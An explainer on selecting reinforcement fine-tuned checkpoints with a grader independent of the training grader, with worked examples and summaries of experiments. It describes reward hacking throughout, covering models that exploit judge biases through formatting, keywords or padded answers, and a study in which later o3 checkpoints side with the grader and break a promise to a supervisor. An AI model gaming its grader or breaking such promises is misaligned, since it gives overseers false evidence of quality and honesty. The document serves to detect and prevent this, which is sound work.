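# Selecting reinforcement fine-tuned checkpoints with a grader independent of the training grader

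## Checkpoints, training graders and gold signals

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) is further training in which a language model samples answers to a set of prompts, a grader scores the answers, and the high-scoring ones become more likely. A customer who buys RFT from a cloud provider supplies the prompts and the grader and gets back a private copy of the model, adjusted to score well with that grader. The provider usually also saves several versions of the copy during training, and someone has to choose which one to release to users. A high score from the customer's grader is poor evidence that the answers got better, because the model was trained to raise that score. The alternative is to compare the versions with a measure that was not used in training.

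Several large providers have sold RFT. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists OpenAI's o4-mini and, by invitation, GPT-5 as models that customers can train. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and two open-weight models. OpenAI is ending its fine-tuning service, and its remaining customers cannot create new jobs from January 6, 2027, according to its *Deprecations* page. Its documentation still contains a compact worked example, and the selection problem is the same whichever provider runs the job.

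### One training step

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* uses the example of a model that answers security questionnaires, which business customers send to a supplier to find out how it protects data. The supplier is a fictional company, Copernicus, with a written security policy. For each question, the model returns a label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and a short explanation.

The *training grader* is the code, model or mix of both that produces the reward during training. Here it combines a string comparison with a second language model, GPT-4o. The string comparison scores the label 1 if it exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o reads the explanation alongside the policy and a reference explanation, and scores it between 0 and 1. The reward is the average of the two scores.

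One example question is whether Copernicus encrypts data in transit. The policy mentions encryption only for stored data, so the correct label is "needs review". The service samples several answers to this question in one training step, and this example assumes four. The explanations and the judge's marks below follow the sample gradings in OpenAI's instructions for the judge, but the labels are invented to fit them.

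| Label | Explanation | Label mark | Judge's mark | Reward | Relative to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| needs review | Encrypted at rest; transit needs a review | 1 | 1.00 | 1.000 | +1.40 |
| needs review | All data is protected with encryption | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 | +0.41 |
| yes | Encrypted in transit and at rest | 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | −0.58 |
| no | Not encrypted in transit | 0 | 0.00 | 0.000 | −1.24 |

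The last column is what drives the update. OpenAI describes its method only as a policy-gradient update, meaning one that shifts the model's weights toward answers with higher rewards. AWS names its algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, who train with the same algorithm, give the arithmetic. From each answer's reward *R*, subtract the mean reward *μ* of the group and divide by the group's standard deviation *σ*:

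advantage = (*R* − *μ*) / *σ*

In the example, *μ* is about 0.47 and *σ* is about 0.38. The service makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, then moves on to the next batch of prompts.

Only differences in reward within the group affect the update. If all four answers had earned the same reward, the model would have learned nothing from the question, which is why OpenAI advises against RFT for a model that already scores at the very bottom or the very top of the scale. The explanation in the second row is too vague to be useful, but the update still makes that answer more likely because its label was right and half the group scored lower. The update uses only the reward, so no part of the step checks whether a customer would accept the explanation.

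### Several candidates from one run

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the model at one point in the training run. Each checkpoint is a complete, usable model, so each is a candidate for deployment. OpenAI's service creates one at every validation step, when the model answers a set of prompts kept apart from the training data, but the service does not keep every checkpoint. A customer can also create one by pausing a job partway.

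Each checkpoint has been through a different number of updates. The last has had the most training and is sometimes the best. The extra updates increased the reward, but it takes a second measurement to tell whether they also improved the questionnaire answers.

The *training score* of a checkpoint is its score from the training grader, on either training or held-out prompts. Researchers also call it the proxy reward, because it stands in for the quality the customer wants. A *gold signal* is a separate, more trusted measure of quality that was not used as the reward, and a checkpoint's *gold score* is its score on that measure. The terms "proxy" and "gold" follow *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which compared the scores of "proxy" reward models with those of a "gold-standard" one.

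Suppose the questionnaire run produces four checkpoints, and the company has the training grader and a more trusted grader score each checkpoint's answers to the same 300 unseen questions. All figures are invented.

| Checkpoint | Training score | Gold score | Proxy-gold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 50 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Step 100 | 0.74 | **0.66** | 0.08 |
| Step 150 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
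| Step 200 | **0.90** | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The *proxy-gold gap* is the training score minus the gold score for the same checkpoint, on the same prompts and the same scale. If the gold grader scored harder prompts or used a different scale, the difference would mean very little. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used the same prompts, grading criteria and formula for adding up the marks for both scores, so any gap had to come from the graders' judgments.

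*Selection loss* is the gold score of the best available checkpoint minus the gold score of the chosen checkpoint. A company that selects by training score deploys step 200, for a selection loss of 0.66 − 0.55 = 0.11. Stopping the run at step 50 would have given it a checkpoint with a higher gold score for a quarter of the training. The selection loss is 0.05 for step 150 and zero for step 100.

Checkpoints should be selected by gold score rather than by the smallest gap. The gap is smallest at step 50, where the two graders agree best but the model has not learned much yet. The size of the gap is also hard to interpret, since a gold grader may simply be stricter. If this one had marked every checkpoint 0.10 lower, all four gaps would grow by 0.10, but the order of the checkpoints and the selection loss would not change. Yang and colleagues therefore do not interpret the size of the gap.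 They watch how the two scores move over the run, because a fixed difference in strictness cannot make one score fall while the other rises.

### Held-out prompts and a held-out grader

Practitioners have long tested models on examples kept out of training. RFT services build this in. OpenAI, for example, asks for a training set and a test set and reports the average reward on each. Testing on held-out prompts catches memorisation. A model that had only learned to attach "needs review" to the question about encryption in transit would score well on the training questions and badly on new ones. AWS tells customers to watch for this pattern, in which training rewards rise while validation rewards fall, and calls it overfitting.

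The validation reward, however, comes from the same grader as the training reward. Suppose the GPT-4o judge overscores any explanation that cites a section of the policy by name, whether or not the section is relevant. If the model learns to add such citations, they will raise its score just as much on questions it has never seen, because the same judge scores those answers. Both reward curves will rise together, and the job will look healthy.

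Raising the training score by exploiting the grader's errors or omissions, rather than by doing the task better, is called *reward hacking*. The judge's fault in the example is an *exploitable error*, one that the model can learn to trigger. Graders also make random errors, but the model can't learn to trigger those reliably, so they mostly add noise. To detect an exploited error, one has to hold out the grader, which means scoring the same answers with something that was never the reward. Held-out inputs "do not guard against learning the scoring function," as a practitioner's blog post, tianpan.co's *the fine tune that overfit to your eval rubric* (2026), puts it.

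OpenAI distinguishes overfitting from grader hacking more clearly than Microsoft does. OpenAI warns that a model with a good validation score may have overfit to its training data or may have learned to hack the grader. In its guide, Microsoft describes a large divergence between training and validation reward metrics as a sign of reward hacking. A hack could in principle work only on the training prompts, but a divergence between two scores from the same grader is primarily a symptom of memorisation, and a hack that carries over to new prompts produces no divergence. In a later post, Microsoft (2026) describes a better symptom of hacking, evaluation scores that improve while the visible quality of the output gets worse. However, the first remedy it recommends is still a held-out evaluation set with varied, realistic inputs, which changes the prompts but not the grader.

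However, *azure-ai-fine-tuning*, a guide for Microsoft's platform listed on SkillsMP, a directory of instructions for AI agents, recommends identical grading logic for training and evaluation, and warns that using different graders guarantees reward hacking. Its evidence is a run trained with a code-based grader and evaluated with a model judge, where the two scores differed by more than 0.24. Grading that run's saved checkpoints with the code instead of the judge would have closed the gap without changing any of the answers. If the company trusts the judge more than the code, it may well be right to train on the judge, but the judge then becomes the training grader and the company needs some other signal to choose a checkpoint.

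Experiments support the distinction. Yang and colleagues trained a model on medical questions and, every 20 steps, had two judges grade its answers to health questions from outside the training data. The training judge's score kept rising, while the score from a stronger judge, made by a different developer, peaked around step 240 and then declined. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar pattern on held-out test prompts. In each of their four main runs, the training grader's score peaked at the final checkpoint or within one evaluation of it. In the two runs with a weak training grader, however, the scores from a panel of stronger judges peaked mid-run. An engineer who scored held-out prompts with only the training grader would have missed the decline in those two runs.

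The company needs both precautions. If its trusted grader scored only answers to the training questions, a memorised correct answer would score as well as any other correct answer, and the checkpoint would look better than it is. To pick a checkpoint, the company needs a gold score on prompts the model did not train on.

### What can serve as the gold signal

The gold signal can be another model grader, expert ratings or a task outcome. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a large vision-language model as a judge only at evaluation time. OpenAI's *Graders* recommends expert ratings for detecting a hacked grader, since a model that has exploited its grader scores highly with model graders and poorly with human experts. A task outcome shows whether the job got done, and *SeekJudge* (2026) measured it with a rule-based test of completed computer tasks. Training against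 one reward model in that paper raised the pass rate by 30.1 percentage points according to the reward model and by 5.1 according to the test.

For the questionnaire model, these might be a judge from another developer, a security officer who reads a sample of the answers, and a record of how often customers accept a completed form without asking follow-up questions.

"Gold" means only that a signal is more trusted. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, the gold reward model supplied the labels in place of humans, so it was correct by definition. That isn't true of any grader used to choose a checkpoint for real users. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their panel of three frontier models as a stronger reference, not as ground truth. Its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 for agreement with human graders (macro-F1), which is about how well human graders agree with one another.

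Selection loss has the same weakness because the gold score defines it. The checkpoint with the highest gold score automatically has zero selection loss, even if the gold signal is bad. A gold signal can have many errors and still be useful if they affect all checkpoints equally, as the stricter grader's did. The damaging errors are those that grow during training, because the habits that fool the training grader also fool the gold grader. Yang and colleagues concede that comparing two curves cannot by itself rule this out, so they also examined the answers and found that late-stage responses were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists.

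## Why the training grader tends to pick the wrong checkpoint

Part of a checkpoint's training score comes from the quality of its answers, and part comes from the grader's mistakes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias term and noise. The same split works for any training grader:

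training score = true quality + exploited error + noise

True quality is the score a faultless grader would give. Exploited error is the average points per answer that the checkpoint gains from the grader's faults, and it is negative if those faults lower the checkpoint's score. Noise is chance variation, such as a judge marking the same answer 0.50 on one call and 0.75 on the next, and it mostly averages out over many answers.

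Ignoring noise, the training score changes between an earlier checkpoint and a later one by the change in quality plus the change in exploited error. An error of the same size at both checkpoints cancels out, however large it is. If quality has fallen, the grader scores the later checkpoint higher exactly when the error has grown by more than quality has fallen.

The invented questionnaire run shows the difference if we assume that its gold scores equal true quality and give the training grader three patterns of error. Each cell shows the error and, after the arrow, the resulting training score.

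| Checkpoint | True quality | Constant error | Slowly growing error | Fast-growing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 50 | 0.58 | 0.20 → 0.78 | 0.04 → 0.62 | 0.04 → 0.62 |
| Step 100 | **0.66** | 0.20 → **0.86** | 0.08 → **0.74** | 0.08 → 0.74 |
| Step 150 | 0.61 | 0.20 → 0.81 | 0.10 → 0.71 | 0.22 → 0.83 |
| Step 200 | 0.55 | 0.20 → 0.75 | 0.12 → 0.67 | 0.35 → **0.90** |

With a constant error, the grader overrates every checkpoint by 0.20 and still picks step 100. With a slowly growing error, the gap between the proxy and gold scores triples over the run, but the grader still picks step 100. This is because quality falls by 0.05 between steps 100 and 150, while the error grows by only 0.02. In the last column, the error grows by 0.14 between those steps, which more than offsets the same fall in quality. The training score therefore rises by 0.09, and the company deploys step 200.

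A customer who follows the training score usually trains for too long. Quality levels off at the best checkpoint, so if the grader's error is still growing there, even slowly, the training score keeps rising and peaks after quality does. How much quality is lost depends on how steeply it falls after its peak and how long the run continues.

### How training enlarges the error

The update uses only the total reward. If the questionnaire judge gives an explanation 0.1 more for citing an irrelevant section of the policy, that 0.1 affects the model as much as 0.1 earned by a better explanation.

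A trait can spread during training without causing higher reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the spread of a trait to its covariance with reproductive success, with reward in place of reproductive success. In a small simulated model, traits that were not part of the reward function became more common if they were positively correlated with the rewarded quality, and rarer if they were negatively correlated with it.

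Even if the judge almost always accepts a certain kind of bad answer, that fault may stay harmless because the model almost never writes one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied how often a model produced each kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepted it. In every main run where the model exploited a fault, the first fault it exploited was the one with the highest product. In most of their main runs the model exploited nothing, and they had to plant the bad answers through earlier fine-tuning to see any exploitation.

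Reward hacking can take hundreds of steps to appear. Wang and colleagues added a known bias to an ordinary judge, such as a bonus for answers containing self-praise, and trained a small model against it. In six of the eight combinations of bias and dataset they tried, the training score rose while the score without the bonus stalled or fell, starting between step 68 and step 478. Hacking began sooner where the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. The other two combinations showed no hacking. A training grader can therefore rank checkpoints correctly for the first few hundred steps of a run and misrank later ones.

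### Random errors and exploitable ones

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls a grader's error random if it is equally likely for all equally correct answers, whatever the question or wording. The rate of such errors stays constant throughout training. A systematic error depends on something in the question or the answer, such as a keyword, and its rate can change as the model learns.

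Random errors slow training down but leave the ranking of checkpoints alone. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the arithmetic for a grader that marks answers right or wrong. Let *p* be the share of wrong answers it accepts and *n* the share of right answers it rejects. Then

expected score = *p* + (1 − *p* − *n*) × share of right answers

With *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 0.1, the expected score is 0.2 plus 0.7 times the true share. If the true shares at the four checkpoints were 0.58, 0.66, 0.61 and 0.55, the expected scores would be 0.606, 0.662, 0.627 and 0.585. The order is the same, but the differences are 30% smaller, so detecting them takes more graded answers. Picking the highest of several noisy scores also adds an upward bias, which belongs with the statistics of the comparison.

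Models can learn from very noisy graders. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi survey, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the grader flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But another model in the same experiment collapsed when 30% were flipped. A customer whose grader makes only random errors can still use it to identify the best checkpoint, given enough answers.

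Exploitable errors behave differently. Egashira and colleagues trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer exactly, and introduced controlled errors into the checker. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, against 85.6% with a correct checker. When the accepted word was "python" instead, accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model had learned to write something that looked like Python code and make up the number it printed. "Certainly" did less damage because answers that opened with it usually went on to do the sum.

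The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict how much it harmed the models. With a checker that accepted wrong answers close to the true value on either side, the models' performance plateaued. When the researchers limited the fault to one side, the checker made fewer errors at first but the models ended up worse, apparently because they learned to aim consistently too high or too low. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found something similar with judges of creative writing. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered at once. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the model trained against the judge that answered at once reached a higher peak on the gold measure. The two kinds of judge had also been trained differently, so reasoning itself may not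 be the cause. Either way, a customer who tests the grader on a few hundred sample answers before training learns only how large its error is at step 0, while the ranking of checkpoints depends on how that error grows during training.

Some systematic errors are harmless. If the string comparison in the questionnaire example rejects "Needs review." because of the capital letter and the full stop, the model soon learns to write the label in the form the comparison accepts. The training score rises while quality stays the same, and the exploited error only climbs from a negative number towards zero. This often happens early in a run, and it is another reason not to treat a widening gap as proof of hacking.

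### The fitted curve and its peak

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives a formula for the rise and fall of gold scores as the model moves away from the starting model. The formula measures that distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which can be estimated from many answers sampled from the trained model. For each answer, the probability under the trained model is divided by the probability under the starting model, and the estimate is the average of the natural logarithms of these ratios. The KL divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and an answer that has become 20 times as likely counts as about 3 in that average.

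Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the gold reward followed

gold(*d*) = *d* (*a* − *b* ln *d*)

where *a* and *b* are positive constants fitted to the runs, and the starting model's reward is set at zero. The peak is where the slope is zero:

slope = *a* − *b* ln *d* − *b* = 0

ln *d* = *a*/*b* − 1

*d*\* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1)

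The slope falls as *d* grows, so this point is a maximum. Substituting it into the formula gives a peak reward of *b* × *d*\*.

If *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.2, then *a*/*b* − 1 = 2, so the peak lies at *d*\* = exp(2) ≈ 7.4, where the gold reward is 0.2 × 7.4 ≈ 1.48. If training continues to *d* = 12, the gold reward falls to 12 × (0.6 − 0.2 × 2.485) ≈ 1.24, and choosing that last checkpoint gives a selection loss of 0.24. At *d* ≈ 20 the gold reward is zero, and the model is no better than before training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also observed that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so *d* grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A 200-step run that ends at *d* = 12 would therefore have peaked around step 123.

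The gold reward model in these experiments had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on human preferences. The researchers used its labels to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. They could do this scoring as often as they liked, whereas collecting human ratings that often would have been far too expensive.

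Gao, Schulman and Hilton also explain why random noise alone couldn't have produced the fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects for both gold reward and noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy score is real, so the gold reward still rises whenever the proxy score does. Because the measured gold reward turned down instead, they mainly blame answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

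A customer cannot use the training curve to work out *d*\* and stop there, because the proxy score keeps rising past the gold score's peak without any visible change at that point. The researchers also could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score. Calculating *d*\* requires the constants *a* and *b*, which come from fitting gold scores, so anyone who can estimate them already has a gold signal and might as well use it to choose the checkpoint.

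Using constants from another run would be risky because the peak depends on them exponentially. With *a* at 0.6 and *b* at 0.20, *d*\* is 7.4. Raising *b* to 0.25 lowers *d*\* to 4.1, and reducing *b* to 0.15 increases *d*\* to 20. In the original experiments, *b* changed with the size of the proxy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounts for the amount of data used to train the proxy. In the paper's theory and experiments, the achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons, whichever is smaller. Past the point where the two are equal, further optimisation risks making the model worse. A company that only prompts GPT-4o to act as a judge has no such number of comparisons to put into the formula.

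The general shape has held up better than any particular constants. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fit methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold measure. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the same pattern with non-reasoning language-model judges, whose rewards kept rising after rewards from a gold-standard judge had begun to fall. But models trained against reasoning judges in that study earned very high rewards from the gold-standard judge, so a better training grader may postpone or avoid the fall.

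### Unseen questions, same judge

Testing on held-out questions catches memorisation, but if the training grader scores the answers, the grader error that the model learned to exploit still inflates the score. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) nevertheless treats a rising held-out score from the judge that supplied the reward as support for choosing a checkpoint by that score. The paper acknowledges that the judge had not yet been compared with people or other judges.

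*When the Judge Gets Played*, an April 2026 blog post by Jinyan Su, describes what can go wrong. Su trained each of four base models with four mixtures of rewards, for a total of 16 runs. One reward came from GPT-4o, which compared the model's answers to questions from the HotpotQA dataset with reference answers. To monitor progress, Su also had GPT-4o grade answers to questions from SimpleQA, which no run used for training.

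A 4-billion-parameter model trained only on HotpotQA stayed near 5% on SimpleQA for about 400 steps. Over the next few hundred steps, its scores on SimpleQA and on the training questions both jumped to about 95%. By the usual test for overfitting, this was an excellent result, because the improvement carried over in full to unseen questions from another source.

Su then checked whether the answers contained the reference answer, or at least its significant words. This is a crude test, but formatting can't sway it. These are the results for 150 SimpleQA questions, for the 4-billion-parameter model before training and after two of the runs:

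| Model | Judged correct | Contains the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Trained on a mixture of rewards | 4.7% | **10.0%** |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | **31.3%** | 6.7% |

The 31.3% was measured separately at the end of training. It is far below the 95% on the training-time curve, and Su doesn't explain the difference. Even so, the judge ranked the three models in exactly the opposite order to the reference check. The differences in the last column amount to only a few questions, so they don't show that the HotpotQA-only model got worse at SimpleQA, but the judge's scores indicated a sixfold improvement where there was none.

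The model had learned to write in a style with headings, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context", and GPT-4o was more likely to accept wrong answers in that form. GPT-4o had this bias before the training began. When Su had it reformat the untrained model's answers in a similar way, without changing their content, the judged score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. Repeated grading would not have helped, because the model was exploiting a consistent grading error and there was hardly any noise. Five gradings of the final model's SimpleQA answers gave scores between 32.0% and 34.0%.

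Only one of the 16 runs went wrong, and Su caught it because the jump was so abrupt. After switching to a much shorter grading prompt, Su saw no further hacking in many more runs. This is encouraging, but the new judge is also used for both training and evaluation, so a slower drift would be harder to notice.

### When the model aims at the grader

Su's model learned one trick that worked on one judge. A capable model might learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to observe because a model that follows the grader behaves identically to one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

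The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the influence of the grader's preferences from that of OpenAI leadership's preferences. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which OpenAI's grader preferred one coding style, such as compact list comprehensions, and OpenAI's leadership preferred an alternative, such as explicit loops. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks. The more the two copies' coding styles differed in the direction of the grader's supposed preferences, the more the model was following the grader.

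They did this for four checkpoints from a single training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Each checkpoint needed 36 fine-tuned copies to cover three style choices, six pairings of authorities and both directions. The authorities were the grader, the leadership, users and, as a control, fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader. Results for the pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that the later checkpoints were just better at learning from documents.

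The most striking result came from an honesty test in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and then could complete its task only by using it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they had described one that rewards honesty. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

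The rise was clear on two of the four main coding evaluations and weaker or mixed on the other two. The evidence comes from one run of a frontier model, far larger than a customer's fine-tuning job, and the study did not examine which checkpoint would have served users best. It matters for selection because the exploited error can grow through a change in the model's goal, as well as through particular tricks. A model whose goal has changed in this way may also adapt to a second grader if it can guess what that grader scores highly. Holding out the grader would then help less than the simple decomposition suggests.

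### The case for trusting the training grader

There are still decent reasons to choose by training score. The customer wrote the training grader, and it is the most explicit definition anyone has given of a good answer. In the questionnaire example, the label counts for half the reward because the company chose that weight. A second judge that gives most weight to elegant explanations might score another checkpoint higher for reasons the company would reject. The training score is also already computed at every step, whereas a gold score may be based on a few hundred answers from a handful of checkpoints.

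The training grader is often right. *Wnuan* (2026) describes a model for answering questions about a company's proprietary knowledge. Across four training variants, the validation accuracy reward after 100 updates was within 1.2 percentage points, on average, of the final benchmark score, and the variants' gains ranked in the same order on both measures. In the main run, however, accuracy was only one component of the reward. The total reward rose by 0.238, of which accuracy contributed 0.118 and compliance with the required format 0.079, so a customer watching only the total would have seen about twice the gain that came from accuracy.

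Stopping when the training score levels off can also work well. *Critical-State RL* (2026) includes a toy model in which the true reward peaks at 0.565 around step 10 and falls to 0.449 by step 60, while the training score rises throughout. Stopping on the true reward gave an average of 0.560, and stopping once the training score had flattened gave 0.547, only 0.013 lower, without needing to measure the true reward. This method relies on the training score flattening soon after the true reward peaks, as it does by design in this toy model. In the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the proxy score kept growing roughly in proportion to *d*, so a customer who waited for it to flatten would have stopped too late.

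The most practical objection is that a second grader may be worse than the first. Suppose the questionnaire run had gone well, with true quality of 0.58, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.72 at the four checkpoints and a small, steady error in the training grader. Using the training score, the company would correctly pick step 200. Suppose it instead used a second judge without access to the security policy, which marks down specific details because it cannot confirm them. As the explanations become more detailed, this judge's error goes from 0 to −0.03, −0.09 and −0.13, and its scores are 0.58, 0.63, 0.61 and 0.59. The company would then pick step 100, for a selection loss of 0.06 that it would have avoided by using the training grader.

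Real gold judges can be questionable too. The one that Raychev and colleagues used agreed with readers' votes on 79% of story pairs, and a limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive overall. So besides being independent of the reward, the second signal has to measure the same goal as the training grader, and its errors have to vary less from checkpoint to checkpoint than the training grader's errors do.

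The company can still use the training curve to rule out checkpoints. If the training score drops clearly from one checkpoint to a later one, with no sign that the exploited error has shrunk, quality must have fallen, and the company can drop the later checkpoint without getting a gold score. A rising training score doesn't show whether quality has changed, because either better answers or a growing error can raise it.

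## How far training and gold scores separate in measured runs

Few papers report selection loss directly, but several publish enough scores to calculate it. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI published the most complete scores. They trained the same model with a weaker and a stronger grader, kept the other settings the same, and graded the checkpoints with models that never supplied the training reward.

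### Four runs with two training graders

Two runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on medical questions, and two trained it on science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as naming at least three symptoms of a disease. The training grader decided which criteria an answer met. The reward was the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight.

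In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training grader and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI that costs much more to run. Before training, the researchers compared both graders with the majority vote of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both subjects, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Most of GPT-4o-mini's errors gave undeserved credit, which it did on 10% of all medical criteria and 20% of all science criteria, against about 5% for GPT-OSS-120B.

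Every 25 steps, the panel graded the model's answers to the same 300 test questions per subject. To see how much of each new gain was real, the researchers defined an *exploitation rate*. It covers only the criteria that the training grader credits at one checkpoint and did not credit at the previous one:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

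Suppose that at step 125 the model gets credit for criteria worth 40 points that it missed at step 100, and that all three panel members reject criteria worth 18 of those points. The exploitation rate is 18/40, or 45%. The measure is conservative because a criterion counts as exploited only if all three members reject it.

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in the medical run and from 63% to 75% in the science run. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For larger models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate under GPT-4o-mini also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

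The rise may overstate how much the hacking grew. Answers vary from checkpoint to checkpoint, so some criteria lose credit and later regain it even when the model has stopped learning. As real improvement slows, these regained criteria make up more of the newly credited ones, and a lenient grader's mistakes make up a larger share of the total. The gold scores are better evidence of whether the answers got worse.

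The researchers also sorted all 53,447 exploited credits by type, using GPT-5.4 to describe each mistake. In 36% of cases, the grader had given credit when the answer met only part of a criterion that required several things. In another 35%, it had given credit for something the answer never stated, and in the remaining 29%, it had accepted a related but different claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. A better grader of the same kind may therefore make the same types of mistakes, but less often.

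### What the wrong checkpoint cost

Mahmoud and colleagues also checked the medical runs with HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Every 50 steps, GPT-4.1 graded the model's replies to the same 1,000 conversations.

| Step | Panel score, GPT-4o-mini run | HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini run | HealthBench, GPT-OSS-120B run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2457 | 0.2143 | 0.2143 |
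| 100 | 0.3316 | 0.2545 | 0.2660 |
| 200 | 0.3647 | **0.2925** | 0.3029 |
| 250 | 0.3789 | 0.2907 | 0.3070 |
| 300 | 0.3693 | 0.2820 | 0.3173 |
| 350 | **0.3792** | 0.2847 | **0.3190** |
| 400 | 0.3645 | 0.2797 | 0.3134 |
| 450 | 0.3597 | 0.2773 | 0.3159 |

In the GPT-4o-mini run, a customer who chose the checkpoint at the training score's late peak would have deployed one from around step 450. The selection loss on HealthBench is 0.2925 − 0.2773 = 0.0152, or about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers put this loss at 25% of the improvement since step 0, but the scores they list give 19%. The customer would still have had a better model than the untrained one, but would have paid for more than twice as much training as it needed.

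The loss in the same run is 0.0195 when measured by the panel. In the science run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel score was 0.3572 at step 250 and 0.3525 at step 450, a loss of 0.0047. Neighbouring checkpoints in that run differ by more than this, so the loss may be noise. Yet the science run had the higher exploitation rate throughout. A grader can give a lot of undeserved credit and still lead to little loss of quality in the selected checkpoint, as long as the quality of the answers holds steady.

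In the medical runs, the choice of training grader mattered more than the choice of checkpoint. At step 450, the run trained with the GPT-OSS-120B grader scored 0.3159 on HealthBench, 0.0234 above the best checkpoint of the GPT-4o-mini run. The GPT-OSS-120B run's selection loss at that step was about 0.003. For a customer who can afford it, training with the better grader is probably the first thing to pay for.

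Yang and colleagues tried a fix that needed fewer resources. They left out a random part of each rubric at every training step so that the model could not rely on any one criterion being rewarded. With models of 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters, this raised the gold judge's score by up to 3% on a hard subset of HealthBench and up to 7% on a benchmark of research questions. It also narrowed the gap between the two judges' scores. Leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best.

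### When the rubric is the problem

The GPT-OSS-120B runs look healthy when every grader uses the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three-judge panel compare answers from the last checkpoint of the medical run with the untrained model's answers on 500 questions. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

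The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained model | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | **5.63** |
| Factual correctness | **4.85** | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | **5.71** | 2.80 |
| Relevance | **5.91** | 4.82 |
| Overall | **4.91** | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers met more criteria and contained more claims, including more false ones. The researchers present this link as a correlation and did not test it by retraining with a more balanced rubric.

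If the overall rating is the gold score, deploying the last checkpoint has a selection loss of at least 1.02 points on the seven-point scale, because the untrained model, which was also available, scored that much higher. The loss may be larger, since an early checkpoint could have beaten both. A customer should therefore include the untrained model (step 0) in every comparison. Even an accurate second grader would have missed this problem if it used the training rubric, because the training grader was applying that rubric more or less correctly.

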